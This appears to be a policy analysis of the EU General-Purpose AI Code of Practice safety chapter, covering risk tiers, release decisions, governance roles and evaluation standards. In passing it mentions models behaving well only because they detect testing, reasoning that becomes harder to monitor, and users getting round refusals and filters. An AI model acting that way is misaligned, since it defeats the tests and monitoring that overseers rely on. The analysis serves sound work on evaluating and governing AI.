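The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that the drafters chose the harms that laboratories already knew how to test for. Bias is among the easier things to test. An evaluator can give a model a thousand pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. False statements are also fairly easy to count when the questions have known answers.

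Two of the four fixed risks, loss of control and manipulation, are much harder to test than the others. A model may behave well in a test for loss of control only because it detects that it is being tested. A convincing study of manipulation needs human volunteers and often long conversations. If the risks had been chosen for ease of testing, the list would probably include bias and leave out loss of control. The Code also doesn't include testability among the characteristics it uses to identify a systemic risk.

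A narrower version of the idea seems more plausible. A test can show that a model is biased, but not that the bias has become a problem for society. That depends on how many employers use the model, how much they rely on its scores, and whether the next company a rejected applicant tries uses the same model. The provider would have to learn this from its customers. For some other examples, such as concentration of power, it is hard to think of any model test that would help much.

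The Code's procedure also suits some harms better than others. A signatory tests the model before release and compares the result with a tier it defined in advance. This works for dangers that appear once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Bias has no such level, because a weak model can be more biased than a strong one, and the damage grows with the number of users.

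The choice of risks probably stems mostly from an idea that came before both the tests and the list, namely that the danger lies in what the most advanced models can do. The Act's definition, the companies' own safety policies and the 2023 paper that Bengio and Anderljung helped to write are all based on this idea. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities also overlaps considerably with the Code's fixed list. People who start from this idea will naturally look for harms that grow with capability and design capability tests to find them.

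For harms outside the fixed list, the company's own process determines what gets tested. A provider tests for discrimination only if its staff have classed it as a systemic risk. The AI Office has one useful way to influence that decision, because signatories must take into account any relevant information it gives them when they compile their lists. It could publish evidence about bias in hiring tools, for example, and a signatory that ignored the evidence would be expected to explain why.

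Grok, the model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues treat the case as a combined failure of the model and the platform. The Code gives such images as an example for the open search but doesn't include them on its fixed list. Because generating a picture of a person isn't an ability unique to the most advanced models, a provider could easily decide that the risk fell outside the definition.

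The Commission's own advisers returned to fundamental rights in November 2026 but did not address the Code's list of risks. In Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's news page called a joint statement by the two groups an unusual step. In the abstract, the groups ask for existing law to be kept intact and properly enforced, and for Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They want fundamental rights always safeguarded, which critics of the Code's fixed list can cite, but they call for stronger testing only for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult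 to reverse, which the list's defenders can cite.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 names, including Anthropic, and listed xAI separately. Many of the signatories are small firms with no model in the strictest tier, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. Most of the leading American developers are on the list, which matters more than the total, but DeepSeek is not on it.

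xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the safety chapter wasn't the part that developers found most painful, which fits ALLAI's view that the chapter follows existing industry practice.

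Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, also complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. ALLAI, which criticizes the Code from the opposite direction, also thinks it goes beyond the Act, because it introduces the idea of an acceptable systemic risk.

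Some of the pressure to sign came from the benefits companies expected. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline to sign. Meta remains bound by Article 55 for any model in the strictest tier, but it has not promised to assess the four risks on the Code's list.

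## The Safety and Security Framework: how a company decides that a model may be released

After a signatory lists the risks of its model, it must decide whether to release the model. Under the Code, the signatory writes down in advance how it will judge those risks and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails the criteria it has set.

A company uses two documents to record how it decides whether a model may be released. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) applies to the whole company and describes how the company assesses risks, which risks it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office how it assessed a particular model and why it decided to release it.

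The Framework has to be "state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define this in the chapter's glossary as going beyond best practice, which is whatever the providers of such models generally accept. Copying the policies of other large developers therefore isn't formally enough. The company has to review its Framework at least once a year after a release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The review covers whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including the reasons for any departure.

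### How a test result reaches the decision

A signatory chooses and justifies its own trigger points for the lighter evaluations it runs throughout a model's life. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, illustrates what these might be in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. The developer would test its model at every doubling of effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), after each phase of training that follows the main run, and before giving the model new tools or letting more of its own teams use it. If a light evaluation turns up something worrying, the signatory has to investigate further or run the full process.

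The full process is compulsory before release, and has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. It analyses each risk.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

Model evaluations are part of the analysis. The company also gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past incidents, forecasts and the abilities of rival models. It then works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

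A test result is therefore only one input to the risk estimate. Suppose a model writes working attacks for 40% of a set of known software flaws. To estimate the probability of harm, someone also has to judge how many criminals would use the model, how quickly companies repair such flaws, and how much the criminals could have done without the model. Two careful teams could judge these differently and reach different estimates from the same test result. The company may express its estimate as a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

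The result also has a more direct effect, because the company has to compare what the model can do with its risk tiers.

### Risk tiers and the rule on proceeding

A risk tier is a level of systemic risk that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each of the four fixed risks. It must base them on capabilities, though it may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, as they often wouldn't for bias.

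In the August 2025 version of its sample framework, METR set a cyber tier for models that, after proper elicitation, solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and make its best effort to train and filter the model against harmful requests. METR warned that these safeguards might not be enough for the tier. In the November version, it added that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

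The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories discussed such forecasts with the AI Office in their Taskforce, a group that works out how to apply the Code, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The forecasts matter because some safeguards, such as much stronger data-centre security, take too long to build if a company learns only a week before release that it needs them.

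The tier a model reaches determines which safeguards the company needs, but doesn't bar the model from the market. The company then has to judge whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that they are. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must first reduce them. That may mean holding back the model, restricting who can use it, or withdrawing a model already on sale. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a bad result could also oblige a company to halt a training run or stop its own staff from using a model.

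This rule ties the model's behaviour to the company's conduct more closely than Article 55 does, because a signatory has to compare the result with a criterion it wrote down beforehand. But the company also decides whether the model meets the criterion. A company that wrongly judges a risk acceptable has still followed the procedure, so the AI Office would have to challenge the judgement itself.

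Measure 4.1 does require a safety margin in that judgement. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests failed to draw out everything it can do, or that users find ways round the safeguards. The Code gives no number for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate".

### An invented example: ten simulated attacks

Suppose a company's Framework sets a tier that a model reaches if it succeeds in 50% of its attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. This tier is invented, but the following test results are real. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks. One succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

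Ten runs are too few to show which side of the 50% tier either checkpoint is on, even though one succeeded three times and the other six. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests, and six times or more in about 38%. The exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, so both ranges include 50%.

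The Framework therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. Three rules that all fit the words "50% success" give three different answers:

| Rule | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the tier if it succeeds in at least half the runs | Not reached | Reached |
| The model reaches the tier unless the whole interval is below 50% | Reached | Reached |
| The model reaches the tier only if the whole interval is above 50% | Not reached | Not reached |

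Under the cautious rule in the middle row, a model stays below the tier only if it succeeds at most once in ten runs. The lenient rule in the last row requires safeguards only if the model succeeds at least nine times. That is hard to reconcile with a safety margin, because it lets a company do less when it is unsure about the model. The simple count in the first row has no margin, but a company could add one by applying the safeguards at an observed success rate of 30%, which would cover both checkpoints.

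More runs would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Thirty successes in 100 runs would give an interval of about 21% to 40%, clearly below the tier, but 60 successes would give about 49.7% to 69.7%, which still barely includes 50%.

The intervals also cover only random sampling error. They do not account for testers who gave the model too little computing time, or for a real network with defenders who would notice the attack. The Code's standards for evaluations address such problems, and the safety margin has to be large enough to cover whatever remains.

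The choice of 50% probably matters more than the choice of rule. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and an attacker can try ten times without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even at a success rate of 7%, the bottom of the interval for the weaker result, the chance is about 52%. A company worried about patient attackers would want to set the tier much lower, but it couldn't determine how low from the test.

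### Safeguards and a second assessment

If the invented company uses the cautious rule, finds that its model has reached the tier, and judges the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards under Commitments 5 and 6. The safety measures under Commitment 5, such as filters or giving vetted customers access first, must withstand attempts to break them, such as fine-tuning the model or finding a prompt that gets past its refusals.

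Commitment 6 covers theft of the model. The company names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary defines such a group as around ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must also plan for any stronger attackers it expects, such as a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt if anyone can already download at least one more capable model.

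The company then repeats the process. The model's success rate in the simulated attack will usually be unchanged, because a filter or a customer check limits who can use an ability without removing it, so this time the company mainly needs evidence about the safeguards. If it offers the model only to vetted security firms, it has to assess how good the vetting is and what a dishonest customer could do. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that companies have given such trusted-access programmes less consistent attention than ordinary releases, although the programmes may change a model's risk considerably.

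A model can therefore fail the company's criteria and go on sale some weeks later with the same weights. That's reasonable if the safeguards work, but the release decision then depends on them as much as on the original test.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office does not approve models before release. The company must send it the unredacted Framework within five business days of giving the Framework final approval. The company must give that approval at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so the Office should have about a week to question the tiers. The Model Report is due only by the release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

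So the Office can object to a tier before it knows whether the model has reached it, but it may not see the test results until the day customers get the model. This seems to be a deliberate compromise. Prior approval would let the Office stop a dangerous release, but it would also delay every launch, because the Office has to read several long technical reports a year from each of several companies.

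Under Measure 7.2, the company has to justify in detail in its report why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office can check those conditions later. For example, if the justification depends on nobody finding a general way around the filters, and someone finds one, the company has to update the report. The company also has to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

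The report must contain all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from picking the runs that make the model look good. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, to show how much a low estimate depends on the safeguards. It generally sends an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

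Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who should set the tiers

The main case for letting companies set their own tiers is Coglianese and Lazer's argument that companies know more than the government. If the Commission had fixed a tier in 2024, it might well have chosen a benchmark that every leading model had mastered by 2026, and its slow review of the compute threshold suggests it would have struggled to keep the tier up to date. Different models may also need different tests. A company that sells an autonomous coding agent has more reason to measure long attacks than one that sells a chatbot.

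A company that sets its tiers before the test also has a harder time excusing a bad result. If its Framework sets a tier at 50% and the model scores 80%, the company can't easily claim that 80% was always fine. It could revise the Framework, but it would have to record how and why and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so raising a tier just after a bad result would be easy to spot.

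The first objection to letting a company set its own risk tiers is that it has an interest in the outcome. It can set a tier high enough that its next model, and probably the one after, will stay below it. The company must have one tier beyond the model's current abilities, but a tier at which the model single-handedly shuts down a national power grid would meet that requirement.

Tiers that differ between companies also make the AI Office's work harder. GovAI observes that biological evaluations are already difficult to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company reports that its model is below that company's biological tier and another reports that its model is above its own, the second model might still be safer.

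Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies present value judgements as technical matters. Her best example comes from the tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model was able to do the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but she points out that it is a choice about whether it is better to overrate the model or to miss a danger. The invented company faced the same choice when it picked a rule for uncertain results.

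She also mentions that OpenAI released Astra after finding its reasoning harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend. More tests would not have settled whether that was good enough. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life at which companies make such choices, and to have each company explain what it chose. She does not want the Office to prescribe those choices, because she thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic a goal while the technology moves so fast.

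The Code already does part of this. Its examples of what belongs in a Model Report include a model's reasoning becoming less legible, and under Measure 10.1 signatories keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request. But each company describes these decisions in its own way, so the Office can't easily see which companies are unusually lenient. A common list would fix that with little extra work.

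It would not resolve ALLAI's older complaint that a company shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to bear. The argument from developers' knowledge is weakest here, because a developer knows best which test reveals a hacking ability but has no special insight into how much danger a hospital's patients should accept for the sake of the developer's product. The AI Office could set minimum tiers for the four fixed risks and leave the choice of tests to the companies. It might be able to start without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance the Office gives on the Act.

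### Rivals as a reason to proceed

Companies had their own safety policies before the Code, and at least one has since loosened the part that resembles Measure 4.2. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

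The argument for such a change is that the public gains nothing when a careful company stops alone, because if its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from the developers who worry least. This may be true, but the change makes a company's promise about its own models depend on what its rivals do, and no company can check its rivals' safeguards very well.

Anthropic has signed the Code, and Measure 4.2 has no exception for companies that are behind in a race. Anthropic has therefore promised the AI Office that it will stop if it judges a model's risks unacceptable, even where its own policy would allow it to continue. But a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could still recreate the exception by defining acceptable risk in comparison with its rivals.

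Several companies' policies contain marginal-risk clauses, which generally let a company relax its requirements if a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

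There is some sense in this, because a model that writes excellent attack code adds little danger if anyone can already download another that does the same. For the same reason, the Code exempts a company from the duty to prevent a model's theft when a better model is free to download.

The argument that a model adds only marginal risk is much weaker when every company uses it. Suppose each of ten new models raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% above the level before its release. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution marginal, but together the ten models raise the risk by about 63%. A second model can also add more risk than its test scores suggest, because a criminal banned by the first provider for misuse can switch to the second.

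At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German trade outlet Digital Magazin adds that the Office attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure, but had not yet presented a final method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

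The Code's text would have allowed the Office to be stricter. The Code lets a company reduce some of its duties by comparing its model with another, but only if the other is a "safe reference model". The company must know that model's details well, which usually means having built it or having access to its weights, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A rival's closed and unsafe model meets neither condition. By tolerating marginal-risk clauses, even if only in exceptional cases, the Office has allowed companies to make comparisons with dangerous models that the Code permits only with safe ones. Perhaps it judged that a flat ban would lead companies to make the same argument less openly.

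### Who in the company can stop a release

Commitment 8 assigns the work to people. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of this commitment from the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and gives providers a checklist for putting the measure into practice. The measure distinguishes four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that a signatory fulfils it by assigning them suitably as follows:

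| Responsibility | Task | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and carry out risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for that work, such as a chief risk officer |
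| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The head of product is responsible for the product's risks because this person makes the everyday decisions that create them, and shouldn't be able to say that safety was someone else's job. The other three responsibilities exist because the head of product also wants to launch on time. Banks organise risk in a similar way, and DG CNECT notes that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as one board member in place of a committee.

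The measure's strongest part is that it separates the risk officer from the product side. In the invented example, the head of product would have good reason to prefer the lenient rule for uncertain results. A risk officer who carries out the assessment and isn't responsible for the launch is more likely to insist on the cautious rule. Under Measure 8.2 the company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so the risk officer must have someone who can run the tests.

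The Code doesn't say who makes the final decision to release a model, and it doesn't give a veto to the risk officer or the team that ran the evaluation. A company could require the risk officer's signature or let the chief executive overrule the officer. Either would fit the measure as long as the Framework describes how the company has divided the responsibilities.

Outsiders can check a Framework for these arrangements. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function that takes part in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. These criteria are sensible, but the grades depend on what the Framework contains, and a company can describe a risk committee as powerful even if it meets only twice a year and has never blocked a decision.

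Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which is meant to narrow this gap between the organisation chart and daily practice. The Code's examples of indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. Another is that the company does not retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. If the invented company's chief executive overrules the risk officer and releases the model, the Model Report must describe how the company made that decision. An evaluator who thinks the description is false can report this to the AI Office.

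## The model evaluations that the Code requires

A signatory decides whether to release a model partly by comparing test results with its risk tiers. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the safety chapter set requirements for producing those results, covering the quality of the tests, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the testing of safeguards, and the people, time and access that testers need. They don't name a test that every signatory must run or set a score that a model must pass.

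Most of these rules therefore apply to the testers rather than the model. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the company writes its own test plan, as under a rule on management, but some rules on means limit how it carries out the plan.

### What counts as an evaluation

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Affordances are what the model's circumstances let it do, for example through the tools it can use. Samwald and colleagues give eight kinds of method as examples:

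| Method | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sets | Ask the model questions with known answers, for example about laboratory work with viruses |
| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job, such as finding a flaw in a program |
| Benchmarks | Run a fixed set of questions or tasks, so that they can compare models |
| Red-teaming | Attack the model with prompts or other methods to make it do harmful things |
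| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the model's help with people who don't |
| Model organisms | Deliberately train a model to have a bad trait, and study the trait |
| Simulations | Put the model in an artificial setting, such as a copy of a company's network |
| Proxy evaluations | Use harmless tasks that need the same skills as classified ones |

The company can choose among these methods, and its choice limits what it can conclude. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, the company learns that the model has some knowledge of virology, but not whether it would help an amateur at a laboratory bench. An uplift study measures that help much more directly, but it needs volunteers and often months of work. A study of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in biology, listed among GovAI's publications, came out in February 2026, after the leading developers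 had released newer models.

Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test only covers what its designers thought to look for. Testers have to explore the model for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of its abilities. They must also use what the company has learned from other sources. For example, if police reports show that fraudsters mostly use models to keep up long conversations with their victims, a test of single messages would not cover that use.

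The Code comes closest to setting a pass mark in its rules on "similarly safe or safer" models, which excuse a company from some duties, including outside evaluation. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a safe reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no other reason to think the new model is riskier. Because a low score helps a company avoid these duties, the company has the same reason to elicit its model's capabilities weakly as a provider contesting the compute presumption.

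### Lighter tests during development

The standards in Appendix 3 apply only to the full assessment, not to the lighter evaluations that a company runs at its own trigger points. For those, an automated set of questions run overnight without a specialist would be enough.

That is reasonable for a model that changes every week, because a company can't repeat a month of testing after each change. But a light test with poor elicitation may find nothing, and the company will then see no reason to test more thoroughly until the full assessment. Meanwhile, its own staff may be using the model to write software or run experiments. The full assessment should still catch the danger before customers get the model, although the company may reuse any earlier results that remain appropriate.

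### Rigour and its three parts

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three parts.

*Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. The glossary suggests large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and a close reading of what the model did. Testers should also keep the questions out of the training data. Test makers can help by putting a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test's files so that developers can find those files and remove them before training.

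*External validity* means that the result is a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The company can support this by recording how the test differs from the real world. For the simulated attack on a corporate network described earlier, it should record whether anyone was defending the network.

*Reproducibility* means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company might show this through peer review, or by giving the AI Office its test data and code through a secure channel.

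The three parts can conflict. Anyone can repeat a test with public questions, but those questions soon end up in training data. A company learns more about the outside world from a realistic exercise with human participants, but nobody can repeat the exercise exactly. The company can ease the first conflict by sharing secret tests with the Office, but it has to find its own balance for the second.

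### Elicitation

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. Thorough elicitation makes the second kind of failure less likely.

Appendix 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum standards. First, testers must match what the misusers in the company's risk scenarios could do. If a scenario involves criminals who can afford to fine-tune the model, the testers must fine-tune it too. Second, testers must match the model's expected use, so a company that plans to sell a coding agent with a terminal and a web browser must test the model with those tools.

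The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers had reported about their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, while the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". The level of detail varied among the three that reported. Anthropic stated that its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks used "helpful-only" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lack the usual training to refuse. OpenAI reported using such versions of GPT-5 but did not specify in its system card (the public report on a model) which tests used them.

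A company may have done elicitation without describing it in public documents. Three of the five models without an entry also came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025. But xAI has since signed the safety chapter, so for new models it must describe its elicitation to the AI Office in the Model Report.

The number of attempts shows how much these details matter. Suppose a model solves a hacking challenge in 10% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and testers count a success if any one of them works:

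| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported results over five attempts for a virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber evaluations. The right number depends on how quickly someone misusing the model could try again. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked may try 50 times in an afternoon. Someone growing a virus may lose weeks with each failure, so a virology test with very few attempts would better reflect the real danger.

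### Testing the safeguards

A company that relies on filters, refusals or customer checks has to test those as well. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the company must test it. Testers have to find out whether the safeguard works as planned and whether anyone has already got around it, and estimate how likely it is to become less effective.

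Testers should switch the safeguards off as far as they can when they measure a model's capabilities, and leave them on and attack them when they test the safeguards themselves. If a company tests only the version customers will use, and the model gives little help with a nerve agent, it may know little chemistry or it may have refused to answer. The difference matters because someone may find a way past a refusal within a week of release, but can't so easily add knowledge the model never had.

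### Who tests, and with what

Appendix 3.4 requires a team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk, such as biologists working with machine-learning engineers. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent experience, the design of a published and respected evaluation method, and three years of work in a relevant field. One industry respondent asked for overly detailed credentials to be removed from the drafts, arguing that varied expertise is valuable. The final text lists these credentials only as indications.

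The team must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

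The most concrete requirement concerns the time allowed for evaluation, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a company that allows that much time has to stop making changes earlier or show that its results from an earlier version still hold.

These testing duties are process duties, so an inspector could check them from the company's records. Judging whether the team's tests were good takes much more skill and depends partly on the state of the science.

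### What common benchmarks cover

Companies could most easily meet a testing duty by running benchmarks that are already widely used. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how far these benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

The researchers started from the benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out tests of coding and mathematics and kept five: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ (a test of social bias). Adding Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts, brought the total to 194,955 questions. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests.

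Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (to state false things as fact), and 31.2% tested lack of reliability. A question can count toward more than one category. Only 31 questions in the collection tested offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 tested capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

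The researchers also grouped the labels under the Code's four fixed risks:

| Risk | Share of questions with a related label | Questions that directly test the main capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high because the grouping includes hallucination and bias, and a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination. A model can answer such questions correctly and still be very good at manipulating people.

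Other figures should also be read with care. Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 are labelled as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. It's difficult to see how a hard academic question could test that, and the human check included only 30 questions from this exam. The count for MMLU, 115,700, also appears to include a large set of practice questions that developers don't normally report results on. The list of capabilities has 13 entries and omits one of the 14 in the final Code, the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

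None of this changes the main finding, because 48 questions on weapons and cyber-attacks would be far too few even if the labels were somewhat wrong. An MMLU score would give the AI Office almost no evidence about a model's biological weapons risk. The finding applies less to the leading developers, which use specialised tests for these risks. Prandi and colleagues list a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as one that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it isn't among the six they analysed. The evidence supports their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own.

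### Tests aimed at the Code's risks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) looks at benchmarks that target particular harms. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not give the Commission's position. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests quite mature, but tests of harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Existing safety benchmarks often cover a very narrow behaviour, and language models wrote many of the questions, which can make the questions unreliable.

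The study's main proposal is to decide which models belong in the strictest tier by combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks. The AI Office could then also include a model that is less capable overall but unusually likely to help with an attack. To limit the cost, all general-purpose models would first undergo cheap capability tests and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that were capable enough, showed warning signs or were meant for a sensitive use would go on to expensive tests of specific risks.

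The second trigger addresses a weakness in the compute threshold, which does not measure what a model tends to do. But the low-effort first round would rely on tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas where Vanschoren finds the tests least developed. A model might therefore pass only because the tests are poor.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The study's example of a measure for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that limit. Vanschoren recommends a standing group of experts to review benchmarks, with updates about every six months. The AI Office could do this under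 the current Code, because the Code requires state-of-the-art tests, and that standard changes with the science.

More recently, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 existing public safety benchmarks under the Code's four fixed risks and ran them on 18 models. They gave each model the original item, then reworded or reframed versions, and then a scenario that placed the same request in a longer conversation with invented documents. They left the results on the original items out of the final score because a model may have seen those items in training.

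Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means safer. The dashboard shows either a model's average over all the changed versions or a worst case that counts only its lowest result on each item. Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50, respectively.

Part of this fall comes from how the score is calculated. If a model has a 90% chance of behaving safely on each of five versions of a request, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of behaving safely on all five. Its score would fall by 31 points even if it had no hidden weakness. The worst case is still often the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

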